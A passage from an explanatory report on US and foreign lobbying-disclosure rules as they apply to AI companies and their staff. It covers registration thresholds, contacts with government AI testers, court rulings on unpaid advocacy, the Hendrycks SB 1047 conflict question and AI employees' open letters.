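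In February 2026, the US Attorney's Office had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals working on lobbying disclosure cases, with prosecutors available when needed. Its full-time civil investigator had retired. The office had received 12,391 referrals over missing reports for the years 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had since filed in about 46% of those cases. Many of the rest concern people who no longer work for the firm, so not all of them are evasion. Officials told the auditors that they had enough resources.

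These findings cover only people who have already registered. The law does not require GAO to look for companies that should have registered but did not, so the high compliance rates are not evidence that the register is complete.

### Contacts with the government's AI testers

The gap in the list of officials matters for AI because much of the federal government's technical work on frontier models takes place at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If an Anthropic engineer tries to persuade one of the center's career scientists that a proposed test is too strict, she is not making a lobbying contact, and her time does not count toward the 20% unless she is also preparing to approach a covered official. Raising the same point with the Commerce secretary would be a lobbying contact, and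 the time would count.

Two exceptions would often apply even if the center's staff were covered. Comments that respond to a published request for information are exempt, and so are communications that a federal contract requires. A company that had contracted to help the center with testing could discuss the tests without reporting those discussions. According to U.S. House of Representatives guidance, the contract exception would not cover an attempt to change policy. But in a conversation about how to measure a dangerous capability, it is hard to separate what the contract requires from an attempt to change policy.

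An executive order of June 3, 2026 has made the position of some officials uncertain. It moved many career jobs into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which makes their holders easier to dismiss. The list of jobs in the Federal Register's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) includes policy advisers at NIST under four job descriptions, but does not show whether any work for the AI center. It also includes many export policy analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of AI chips. The employees changed category on the day of the order, according to Kupor's *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026).

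The order describes these jobs as having a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The Lobbying Disclosure Act uses the same words for one group of covered officials, and both texts refer to the same section of federal employment law. Read literally, the Act may now cover the listed advisers and analysts. Against this reading, the official guidance limits those words to Schedule C employees, but it dates from February 2025, lacks the force of law and does not address the new category. The House Clerk's notices through July 2026 do not mention the category either.

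The new category would also have required many of the same employees to disclose their finances publicly, but the Office of Government Ethics' *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements* (2026) preserved each job's earlier status. That decision does not bind anyone interpreting the lobbying law. A court could also undo the reclassification, which Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) challenges. While the question remains open, a cautious company would treat the listed officials as covered.

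### The policy staff whom lobbying data miss

Unlike most corporate policy staff, the policy lead in the example is named in the public record. Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, tried to count the others. They searched data on about 100 million workers, from public LinkedIn profiles, for job titles containing terms such as "government affairs" and "public policy". Since titles can mislead, they used GPT-4 to identify which of tens of thousands of job advertisements described real policy work. Its classifications matched their own in 95.8% of 500 test cases. They then used the results to estimate how likely each title was to be a policy job, given the company's industry and size.

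Researchers found 258,722 policy workers in the United States, compared with 12,923 lobbyists in the disclosure data for the same companies. Excluding jobs that involve only regulatory compliance left 167,417 policy workers, still 13 times the number of lobbyists. The average Fortune 100 company had about 52 policy workers and 18 lobbyists, including external ones. Meta had about 126 policy workers and 64 lobbyists. Policy teams at these large companies grew from about 40 people in 2010 to nearly 70, while the number of lobbyists hardly changed.

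These figures do not show that 12 out of 13 corporate lobbyists are avoiding registration, because the researchers could not observe what policy workers do each day, and many have little to do with officials. When the researchers sorted the job advertisements by main function, 42% were for regulatory compliance, 16% for advocacy with policymakers and 15% for policy research. Another 20% were not for policy jobs, so the headcount is probably somewhat high. If 16% of the 258,722 workers were advocates, there would be about 41,000 of them, roughly three times the number of registered lobbyists. This comparison is rough, since some of the advocates are already registered and others deal only with state governments.

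Hall and Sun think policy teams mostly do preparatory work for lobbyists. Nearly 70% of the lobbyists had worked in government, compared with less than 2% of the policy workers, which suggests that companies do not hire policy workers for their connections. Yet some of the job advertisements they quote call for direct contact with officials. Amazon wanted a manager to represent it before "state executives, policymakers, pharmacy boards", and Netflix wanted someone to develop relationships with federal and state officials.

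The study is therefore strong evidence that disclosure data understate what companies invest in politics, and much weaker evidence of illegal lobbying. A policy analyst who writes the arguments but never contacts an official is not legally a lobbyist. If her employer is registered, her time should still count toward its reported spending, as the researcher's did in the example. The figures also come from large, established companies in the Fortune 100, which does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. A young company whose founders do much of its political work might have a smaller policy team and a larger share of contacts that nobody attributes to a named person.

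### Registers elsewhere

California has a higher time threshold than the federal government. An employee becomes a lobbyist if she spends at least a third of her paid time in a calendar month communicating directly with state officials to influence legislation or agency action. Background research does not count. The policy lead, at 30%, would not qualify even if she spent all of that time talking to officials. An outside lobbyist qualifies with $2,000 of income in a month. California also requires organizations without a lobbyist to file reports if they spend $5,000 or more in a quarter on trying to influence the state. This rule could cover a company that relies on its researchers and chief executive to lobby, which federal law would not cover.

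The United Kingdom's register, created by a 2014 law, covers only consultant lobbyists. They must register if they are paid to communicate personally with ministers or permanent secretaries, the top civil servants in each department, on a client's behalf. In-house staff are exempt however much they lobby, so none of the three employees would have to register to meet a minister. A consultant who made the same case for the company normally would. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organizations, which might make the chief executive's visit public. A conversation with a specialist at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, would appear in neither the register nor these lists.

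The European Union's Transparency Register covers far more activity. It sets no minimum for time or money spent, and it covers in-house staff as well as consultants. An organization that wants to influence EU policy gives an annual estimate of its lobbying costs and the number of people involved, though it does not have to name them all. It must register to get certain kinds of access, such as meetings with European commissioners. The European Commission also publishes its managers' meetings with lobbyists. The company in the example would appear on the register, and so would the chief executive's meeting with a commissioner. A researcher's call to a technical specialist below management level at the EU's AI Office might not be publicly recorded.

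Companies and nonprofits in Canada used to have to register after 32 hours of lobbying in four weeks, which is 20% of one full-time job. Since January 19, 2026, the threshold has been eight hours, according to Ganguly's *When “Business as Usual” Becomes Lobbying* (2026). Canada adds together the hours of all employees. The researcher and the chief executive together spend about 22 hours on lobbying in an average four weeks. Without a policy lead, their company would not have had to register under the old threshold, but it would under the new one.

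### Reforms and their cost to small groups

Straus writes that Congress could, among other options, change the definition of lobbying, set new disclosure thresholds or increase funding for enforcement. For AI companies, the simplest change would be a lower time threshold. At 5% of working time, or 26 hours a quarter, the researcher in the example would become a lobbyist, but the chief executive would not. Congress could also follow Canada and combine the hours of all a company's staff, so that companies could not avoid registration by spreading the work among many people.

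Counting employees' hours together could burden small groups. A nonprofit with four employees reaches Canada's threshold if each lobbies for half an hour a week. The US money threshold would exempt many such groups if Congress kept it. An employee who costs a charity $25,000 a quarter and lobbies for a tenth of her time accounts for $2,500, far below the $16,000 threshold. Groups concerned with AI risk that spend over $100,000 a year on lobbying already exceed that threshold, so most of them probably register now and would mainly have to add names to their registrations.

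The paperwork seems manageable. Of 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's questions, 85 found the quarterly reports very or somewhat easy. But these lobbyists already file, and many have support staff, so a three-person nonprofit that had never filed might find it harder.

A more serious problem is that the label could deter experts, because governments sometimes attach restrictions to it. In January 2009, for example, the Treasury secretary limited lobbyists' contacts with officials who distributed emergency economic funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying the Executive Branch* (2011). A safety researcher who briefs Congress a few times a year might stop if the briefings made her a registered lobbyist. Congress could avoid this by having the company list her as a contributor, without giving her the legal status or personal filing duties of a lobbyist.

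Widening the list of covered officials would do more to bring lobbying of the AI testing center under the registration rules than any change in the time threshold. Congress could cover career staff of any rank who design tests or draft standards for frontier models. One objection is that testers and developers talk constantly, and having to report every technical question would discourage conversations that improve the tests. A narrower rule could cover only attempts to change a test, standard or policy. Companies would have to judge which conversations qualify, but they already do this when they deal with covered officials under a contract.

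Neither change would show who met whom. Companies would have to report the date and subject of each contact, along with the official and employee involved. Canada already requires monthly reports of arranged conversations with senior officials. If the duty covered every employee of a registered company, the chief executive's three meetings would become public even though he spends only 4% of his time on lobbying. Large companies could manage this easily because they keep calendars and employ compliance staff. A small group that depends on dozens of short conversations with congressional aides would spend a larger share of its time on the reports.

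The government could take on that burden instead by publishing its officials' meetings, as the European Commission and British ministers do. This would require almost nothing of small groups and would not depend on whether a company has correctly classified its staff. However, it would rely on officials to keep honest records, and the existing systems mainly cover senior people. For frontier AI, the most useful version would include the staff of the testing center. A public list of meetings would be enough, because it would let journalists and rival groups ask what a company wanted without requiring the company to publish its test results.

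## Whether unpaid representation should be treated like paid representation

A retired AI executive who lobbies senators without pay does not have to register as a federal lobbyist, but other laws make no exception for unpaid work. A full-time federal employee who represents a friend's company before a government agency may commit a crime even if she is unpaid. Ohio and Missouri both applied their lobbying laws to unpaid private citizens and lost in court.

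### The arguments over pay

Paid advocates will usually argue for whatever their client wants and stop when they are no longer paid, while someone who works on a bill without pay probably believes in it. Money also lets a company buy more advocacy than its ideas would attract, since it can hire more lobbyists whether or not anyone finds its position convincing. Pay can also form part of a corrupt bargain. A legislator might trade a vote for a lucrative lobbying job after leaving office, but is unlikely to trade one for an unpaid lobbying role.

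The First Amendment is another reason to treat unpaid advocates leniently. It protects the right to petition the government, and courts regard conversation about political change as core political speech, which gets the strongest protection. Having to fill in forms, pay a fee and risk a fine for mistakes may deter a volunteer from taking part, but it will not deter a salaried lobbyist whose employer handles the paperwork.

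The case for equal treatment is that a fee is only one way to gain from a policy. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of her employer's shares. A bill that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost her $20,000, whether or not anyone paid her to oppose it. Those shares don't count under federal lobbying law unless the company gave them to her in return for lobbying. An unpaid adviser may also hope for a job at the company or feel loyal to the people who run it. A former legislator whose old colleagues like him can get a meeting with them even if he is unpaid.

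Much of this disagreement is about what the rules are for. If they are meant to stop officials from trading favors for money, there is little reason to apply them to an advocate who neither gives nor receives money. But whom she represents matters more than her pay if the rules are meant to show officials and voters whose interests are behind an argument.

### Two criminal statutes for serving officials

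Congress has used both approaches for people who already work for the government. Section 203 of the federal criminal code, headed *Compensation to Members of Congress, officers, and others* in the U.S. Code, bars paid representation. The crime has these elements:

1. A member of Congress, federal judge, officer or employee seeks, accepts or agrees to accept compensation.
2. The compensation is for representing someone else, and the representation falls outside the person's official duties.
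3. The representation takes place while the person holds the government post, even if a colleague or business partner does the representing.
4. It takes place before a federal department, agency, court, officer or similar body.
5. It concerns a "particular matter", such as a contract, application or investigation, in which the United States is a party or has a direct and substantial interest.

A company that knowingly offers or pays the compensation commits the same crime.

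Unlike section 203, section 205 (*Activities of officers and employees* in the U.S. Code) applies whether or not the representation is paid. It bars federal officers and employees from acting as anyone's "agent or attorney" before the same kinds of bodies on the same kinds of matters, but it does not name members of Congress, as section 203 does. The federal ethics office's guidance, *Communications with the Government*, gives the example of an Energy Department engineer who may not go with a neighbor to the Social Security Administration to help sort out the neighbor's benefits, even for free. The ban applies even though the engineer has no influence there and the matter is unrelated to her job.

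The history of section 203 suggests a reason for this apparent harshness. The statute descends from an 1864 law. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *18 U.S.C. § 203 and Contingent Interests in Expenses Recoverable in Litigation* (1998), the law's sponsors wanted to stop officials from using their positions to influence government decisions, and to keep them at the work the public paid them for. The sponsors thought that an official's status alone could sway a decision. For instance, a senator who represented someone before a court-martial would be addressing officers whose promotions depended on the Senate, and the officers would feel that pressure whether or not the senator took a fee.

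The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that section 203 covers only payments made in exchange for representation. The Office of Government Ethics' *Clarification of Interpretation of 18 U.S.C. § 203* (1999) adopts the same reading. An engineer's salary for building AI models would therefore probably fall outside section 203, but the salary for a job that includes arguing with agencies could be covered. Section 205 applies regardless of pay, so an official who spoke for the company could not avoid that section by showing that her salary was for something else.

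Pay still matters in some of section 205's exceptions. A federal employee may represent a colleague in a disciplinary case, or a nonprofit group made up mostly of federal employees and their families, only if she is unpaid. But she may represent her parents, spouse or child even for pay, if the official responsible for her appointment approves and she has no official role in the matter.

### The part-time official from an AI company

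Both statutes are much looser for special government employees, officials appointed for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. An AI company's engineer is more likely to serve this way than as a full-time official, because she can keep her company job.

For these officials, sections 203 and 205 apply only to specific-party matters, which are those involving identified parties, such as a contract or an investigation of one company. Even then, they apply only if the official has worked on the matter personally and substantially for the government, or if it is pending in the agency where she serves. The ban on matters pending in her agency does not apply if she has served there on no more than 60 of the past 365 days.

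Suppose the engineer serves part-time at NIST, the federal standards agency, and also speaks to it on her company's behalf. The table compares how the two statutes apply to her and to a full-time official who does the same.

| Subject of the conversation | Full-time official | Part-time, 60 days or less | Part-time, more than 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposed rule for all frontier developers | Barred | Not barred | Not barred |
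| The company's testing contract, on which she did no official work | Barred | Not barred | Barred |
| The company's testing contract, on which she did substantial official work | Barred | Barred | Barred |

Under the ethics office's guidance, a proposed rule is a particular matter, so a full-time official may not represent the company on it. But a proposed rule normally has no specific parties, probably even if only a handful of companies would have to follow it. The engineer could therefore advise NIST on Monday and return on Tuesday to argue for a weaker rule as the company's representative. Neither statute would prohibit this, whether or not the company paid her for Tuesday. Separate rules limit what she may work on as an official.

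The statutes' lists of covered bodies also omit Congress. Apparently, neither the engineer nor a full-time official would violate either statute by asking a senator to change a bill.

The narrower reach makes it easier for the government to get part-time advice from people who have other jobs. Most employers of AI experts have views about AI rules, and many companies and universities would not let their staff serve if serving barred them from expressing those views for their employer. This justification is weaker for a company engineer than for a professor, because a general rule can be worth far more to a frontier developer than any single contract. A rule that let every developer skip an expensive test would save the engineer's employer money each time it released a model. Sections 203 and 205 would still bar her from arguing over a small contract she had handled for the government.

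### An unpaid advocate in Missouri

Courts have given private citizens more protection than these statutes give officials. The main decision on unpaid lobbying is *Calzone v. Summers* (2019), which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided by six votes to five.

Ronald Calzone regularly met Missouri legislators and testified before them, often on behalf of Missouri First, a nonprofit of which he was the only officer. Nobody paid him, he gave legislators nothing, and the nonprofit neither received nor spent money. Missouri law still counted him as a lobbyist because it covered anyone an organization had "designated" to influence legislation. He had to register within five days of starting to lobby, pay $10, report his spending every month, and list the bills he had supported or opposed twice a year. Repeat offenders faced up to four years in prison.

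The court applied a test called exacting scrutiny, which judges often use for laws that make people disclose their political activity. The state has to show that the disclosure is substantially related to a public interest important enough to justify the burden on speech. Missouri offered two interests, and the court found that neither met the test.

Missouri first argued that registration helped prevent corruption. Judge David Stras, writing for the majority, answered that the state could target only the exchange of money or favors for official acts. Calzone offered legislators nothing of value, so if they voted his way, he must have persuaded them. Missouri also had other ways to combat bribery, including a rule that classified people who spent $50 or more a year on officials as lobbyists.

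Missouri also argued that legislators and voters needed to know who was trying to influence the law. Stras thought this interest too weak when no money was involved. He wrote that people have a right to speak anonymously about politics, and that legislators could presumably find out for themselves whom they were talking to. He accepted that the state's interest would be stronger if money changed hands. The Supreme Court had upheld a federal registration law in *United States v. Harriss* in 1954, reasoning that Congress was only trying to find out who paid lobbyists, which lobbyists they hired and how much they spent.

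Judge Bobby Shepherd, in dissent, thought the reasoning of *Harriss* applied equally to unpaid lobbyists. The Supreme Court had worried in that 1954 case about interest groups that pose as champions of the public good, and a group can do that through a volunteer. Calzone introduced himself to legislators as a director of Missouri First, whose website recruited members by telling them there was "strength in numbers". He was hardly anonymous, and he could have avoided registration by speaking only for himself. Shepherd considered a $10 fee and some forms a small burden for knowing which organizations were pressuring legislators.

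Stras's answer about legislators is only half convincing, because a legislator can ask a visitor whom she represents but a voter who wasn't in the room can't. Still, the majority had the better case on the facts. Missouri First was effectively just Calzone himself, so voters would have learned little from his registration.

The decision depends on there being neither pay nor spending, and it concerned only Calzone. Three of the dissenters, led by Judge Steven Colloton, asked whether the same rule should apply to both a gardening club member who writes to a legislator and a volunteer lobbyist for the Sierra Club or the National Rifle Association. An AI researcher who speaks through a one-person nonprofit would resemble Calzone. But if a frontier AI company sent a retired executive to the state capitol, paid for his flight and gave him its briefing papers, it would be spending money on his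 advocacy, and he would be speaking for an organization with interests of its own.

### An unpaid former legislator in Ohio

Missouri required disclosure, but Ohio banned some representation. For a year after leaving office, former legislators and legislative employees could not represent anyone before the legislature except a state agency or local government. The legislature's ethics committee read the ban as covering unpaid work.

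After leaving the Ohio House in December 2008, Thomas Brinkman wanted to speak for the Coalition Opposed to Additional Spending and Taxes without pay. In *Brinkman et al v. Budish et al* (2010), Judge Susan Dlott of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio applied strict scrutiny, which required Ohio to show that its law was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. This test is harder to meet than the one applied in Calzone's case.

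Dlott accepted that preventing corruption or its appearance could justify limits on paid lobbying. Ohio conceded that this argument depended on pay, so the state needed another reason to restrict Brinkman. It argued that former legislators have unequal access because they know their old colleagues and how the legislature works. Dlott rejected this argument, relying on *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's decision a month earlier on corporate election spending. The Court had said that special access to officials does not amount to corruption, and that government may not restrict political speech because it disfavors the speaker.

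This ruling makes it hard to ban unpaid representation on the ground that personal connections give people influence even when they aren't paid. Dlott did not treat that advantage as a legitimate reason to silence a former legislator, though one who advises an AI company may well have it.

She then found the law badly designed even for paid lobbying. Ohio had no evidence that the danger of corruption was much lower after a year and a day. The ban covered bills a legislator had never worked on, and it did nothing about gifts or about job offers unrelated to lobbying. She therefore held the law invalid on its face as well as in Brinkman's case.

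Her injunction barred the officials named in the suit, and those acting with them, from enforcing the ban "against Plaintiffs and any others similarly situated". Ohio reads those words broadly, though they could cover only unpaid former legislators. According to the Joint Legislative Ethics Committee's *Ohio's Revolving Door Law*, the ban is still in the statute but nobody may enforce it, and members can register as lobbyists as soon as they leave. A separate ban still prevents them, for a year, from representing anyone on non-legislative matters they handled in office, such as contracts. A district court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, although in *Miller v. Ziegler* (2024) the Eighth Circuit ruled against a Missouri ban on lobbying by former legislators.

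Whether an advocate is unpaid can be hard to establish. According to a footnote in the case, the anti-tax group paid about $13,195 for printing between 2001 and 2009 to a company owned by Brinkman's wife. Dlott still treated Brinkman's lobbying as unpaid, which seems right, since the payments were for printing and began long before he wanted to lobby. But an AI company could reward an unpaid advocate by giving business to a relative, and a rule that covered only the advocate's salary would not apply.

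### A salaried advocate in Texas

Empower Texans, a nonprofit that campaigned for low taxes, paid its president, Michael Quinn Sullivan, a salary but no separate fee for lobbying. Sullivan registered as a lobbyist from 2001 to 2009 and then stopped. *Respondent's Brief in Opposition*, by the Texas Ethics Commission's lawyers Nichols, Enoch and Taylor (2025), puts his pay at $132,399 in 2010 and $128,571 in 2011. During those years he emailed legislators and their staff about particular bills and held regular invitation-only meetings with legislators. He also warned one legislator that his group would lower her rating if she voted for Joe Straus as speaker of the Texas House.

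In 2013 the commission offered to settle for $1,000, but Sullivan rejected the offer in a press release with the word "NUTS". The commission fined him $10,000 in 2014, and he spent the next decade in court.

In *Sullivan v. Texas Ethics Commission* (2022), the Texas Court of Appeals upheld the state's registration law. The court applied exacting scrutiny, as in the Missouri case, and also required the law to be narrowly tailored. It distinguished *Calzone* because the Texas law applied only above certain levels of pay or spending. The law required "the paid mouthpiece of another" to register, but not someone who spoke solely for herself. Sullivan argued that he effectively was Empower Texans. The court replied that a corporation is legally separate from its president, and that Sullivan had not claimed the group was merely his alter ego.

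The Cato Institute's *Sullivan v. Texas Ethics Commission* stresses that Sullivan received nothing extra for contacting legislators. That is no defense under Texas law, which specifically covers an employee who contacts officials on the employer's behalf "as part of his regular employment", even if he receives only his ordinary salary. The rule is sensible, because otherwise any company could avoid registration by putting its lobbyists on a salary and calling lobbying a minor duty.

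The court upheld the finding that Sullivan had broken the law but reversed the $10,000 penalty, because a jury should have decided the amount. The Texas Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court also declined on June 2, 2025, despite supporting briefs from the Texas attorney general and two U.S. senators (docket, *Sullivan v. Texas Ethics Commission*, 2025). This refusal leaves the Texas decision in place but does not endorse its reasoning.

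Nichols and colleagues point out that employees of Planned Parenthood Gulf Coast, Texas Right to Life and the Innocence Project all register as lobbyists in Texas. An AI safety group that pays someone to press legislators for stricter rules is in the same position as a developer that pays someone to press for looser ones.

### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

Dan Hendrycks, the advocate in the best-known dispute of this kind in AI policy, held shares in a company he was not officially speaking for. He founded and directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about catastrophic risks from AI. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reports that he played a big role in drafting SB 1047, the California safety bill. The nonprofit's lobbying affiliate was one of the bill's official sponsors, California's term for outside groups that formally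 back a bill.

Hendrycks was also an investor in Gray Swan AI, which developed tools for auditing AI risks. Critics said he had a conflict of interest because the bill would require developers to undergo audits and Gray Swan could profit from them.

Gray Swan (2024) responded on July 25 that it had no position on the bill, did not design its products to meet the bill's audit requirements and would never become a compliance auditor. It also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict, and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

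The critics reasonably objected to the timing. By the time Hendrycks promised to divest, he had already helped to write the bill and it was before the legislature. Gray Swan's assurance about its business model addressed only part of the objection, because a law that made developers take testing more seriously could raise demand for its other products. Hendrycks's promise also left open whether he would sell the shares or give them up. If he sold them, he could keep any profit the bill had already brought him.

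In Hendrycks's defense, the bill fitted the concerns his nonprofit already campaigned on, so conviction explains his support at least as well as money does. He also gave up the stake, and with it his share of anything the company might later have gained from the bill. People who know how to test AI systems often have ties to companies that do it, and a legislature that refused their help would have to draft its testing rules without their expertise. Unlike Senator Scott Wiener, who carried the bill, Hendrycks held no public office and so did not owe the public impartial judgment. But because he appeared as the head of a public-interest group, legislators had less reason to discount his advice than they would a company lobbyist's, so he should have told them about the stake from the beginning.

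Hendrycks had also advised Elon Musk's company xAI since 2023 for $1 a year, and in November 2024 he began advising Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, for $12 a year. He said he had no equity in either. A law that covered any paid adviser would treat his $1 salary the same as a million-dollar fee, while a law with a minimum payment would not cover it. But xAI builds frontier models, and Hendrycks was close to its owner. That relationship could have made him more sympathetic to the company or given him a chance to press it to be more careful. A legislator would learn more from knowing that he advised xAI than from knowing what it paid him.

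### Where a legislature could draw the line

A rule based on payment for advocacy is the easiest to defend in court, since judges have accepted registration for paid lobbyists since 1954. It is also fairly easy to check, because payments leave records. But it would not cover Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan or the retired executive who works for free. It would also be unclear whether the rule applied to salaried staff unless, like the Texas law, it covered advocacy done as part of a regular job.

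A rule based on any financial interest in the outcome would cover the Gray Swan stake and employees' shares, but it would also cover nearly everyone else. An illustrator who asks her senator for stronger copyright protection against AI companies has a financial interest, as does a taxpayer who wants a tax cut. People petition the government largely because its decisions affect them, so a law that made all of them register would burden the speech that the First Amendment most clearly protects. It would also treat an employee who lobbies for a rule that would cost her money the same as one who stands to gain.

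A narrower duty would be easier to justify. Legislators could ask anyone who helps draft a bill, or who testifies as an expert, to disclose shares and advisory roles in companies the bill would affect. Hendrycks could have met that requirement in a few lines, without registering as a lobbyist. Because legislators can choose whose help they accept in drafting, they could impose this condition without restricting anyone's right to contact them.

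A rule based on the company's authority would apply to advocates who were speaking for the company. It would best serve the purpose of telling officials whom they are dealing with, and it would cover the retired executive. It would not cover Hendrycks's work on SB 1047 unless Gray Swan had asked him to act for it. The main difficulty would be proving that an advocate was speaking for the company, since a company can make its wishes known without giving instructions.

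The hardest case for all three rules is a salaried employee who lobbies in her free time. Suppose the researcher with $2 million of shares takes a day of unpaid leave to urge a state senator to oppose a safety bill that her employer also opposes. She has a financial interest, but so do thousands of her colleagues. If she read about the bill in the news and made the appointment herself, she is acting as a private citizen, but if her manager suggested the trip and the policy team wrote her talking points, she is doing the company's work, and calling the day leave should not change how the rules treat her.

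The Texas judges cited a helpful test from a 1975 opinion of the state's attorney general. Under it, an employee's lobbying counts if it is incidental to her job, on the employer's behalf, and at the employer's "express or implied direction". An investigator could check for implied direction by asking who arranged the meeting, who wrote the material, who paid for the travel, and whether the employee used her job title to get access. Using her title should not be enough on its own, because a senator may reasonably want to know what the visitor does for a living.

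Now suppose the researcher supports the bill and her employer opposes it. If the law made her register as the company's lobbyist, the public record would be false. Registering could also expose her to retaliation, a danger the Eighth Circuit mentioned when it weighed the burden of registration on Calzone. Neither the simple form of the pay test nor the authority test would require her to register, but the financial-interest test would, and her managers could then find her name in the public file.

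The authority test is therefore the best way to handle free-time lobbying, and payment is strong evidence that the company is behind it. An employee or volunteer whom a company sends should count as its representative, paid or not. In the United States, a disclosure rule would probably be legally safer than a ban, given Brinkman's victory. Even a disclosure rule might fail in court if the company spent nothing on the advocate. The legal duty should fall on the company, as it already does for in-house lobbyists under federal law, because the company knows whom it sent and can report this without exposing a volunteer to a fine.

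## Company employees who speak for themselves

An employee engages in personal advocacy when she gives officials or the public her own opinion of a policy, with no instructions from her employer and no authority to speak for it. Her employer may be lobbying for the opposite result, as in September 2024, when 37 employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta publicly supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that all three companies opposed.

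### Employees who backed SB 1047

The 37 belonged to a larger group of current and former AI company staff. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the total at 113, and Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) at about 120. Nineteen of the 37 worked at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They published their statement while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill.

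The signers' most useful claim for Newsom was probably that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. OpenAI was arguing that the bill would slow innovation, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned against prescriptive rules while testing was immature. Outsiders could hardly judge for themselves how mature the tests were, so it mattered that people inside the companies disagreed with their management.

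Some signers worked for companies that did not openly oppose the bill. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had already endorsed it, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. xAI's head of legal therefore shared Musk's position when he signed. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had pressed for amendments and then declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. OpenAI still opposed the bill when the letter appeared, and Newsom vetoed it later that month.

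### Employees who opposed the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" of its models by the military, but Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands too, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. A coalition that included Amazon and Microsoft workers made a similar request to its members' employers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

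Nearly 900 people signed the letter to Google and OpenAI, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's leaders nevertheless made their own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal.

The administration then labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic and said they had signed in a personal capacity. That is believable because the brief helped a competitor, although a win for Anthropic would also make it harder for the government to treat OpenAI or Google the same way.

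Employee protests have sometimes changed a company's conduct. In 2018 Google staff objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the military, and Nolan writes that their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the contract. The military still got what it wanted, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

### When the employer agrees

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter, had 1,324 signers by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said many signers he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

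This time the employers approved. Anthropic said it supported the petition, and OpenAI said it hoped to help develop the tools, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An engineer's signature could still express only her own opinion, but readers cannot separate a chief executive's opinion from the position of a company that endorses the same text.

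thezvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. A junior employee takes little risk by signing what her chief executive has signed, and might feel some pressure to do so. The 15 OpenAI employees who contradicted their company in 2024 gave stronger evidence that they were acting on their own beliefs.

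Job titles can also make it harder to tell personal advocacy from company advocacy. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a list of signers that includes research scientists, recruiters and an Anthropic account executive for the public sector. The list also includes Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of public benefit, who speaks for the company on regulation. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark defended the company's policies in the press and on X, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A disclaimer would not have made those posts personal advocacy.

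Whether a manager asked an employee to sign a letter is a much better sign of who is speaking than whether she signed it during working hours. An engineer who signs at her desk has used only a minute of company time. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter *Pacing the Frontier* organizational support, according to The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*. The Review considers the letter part of a premeditated campaign, but its evidence for that is largely shared donors, past jobs and personal connections.

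### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, signed the July letter while at Anthropic. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

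He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so, like other signers of the July letter, he stood to lose money from a slowdown.

Coxon did not reveal any wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead the company to cut corners. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label of whistleblower and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

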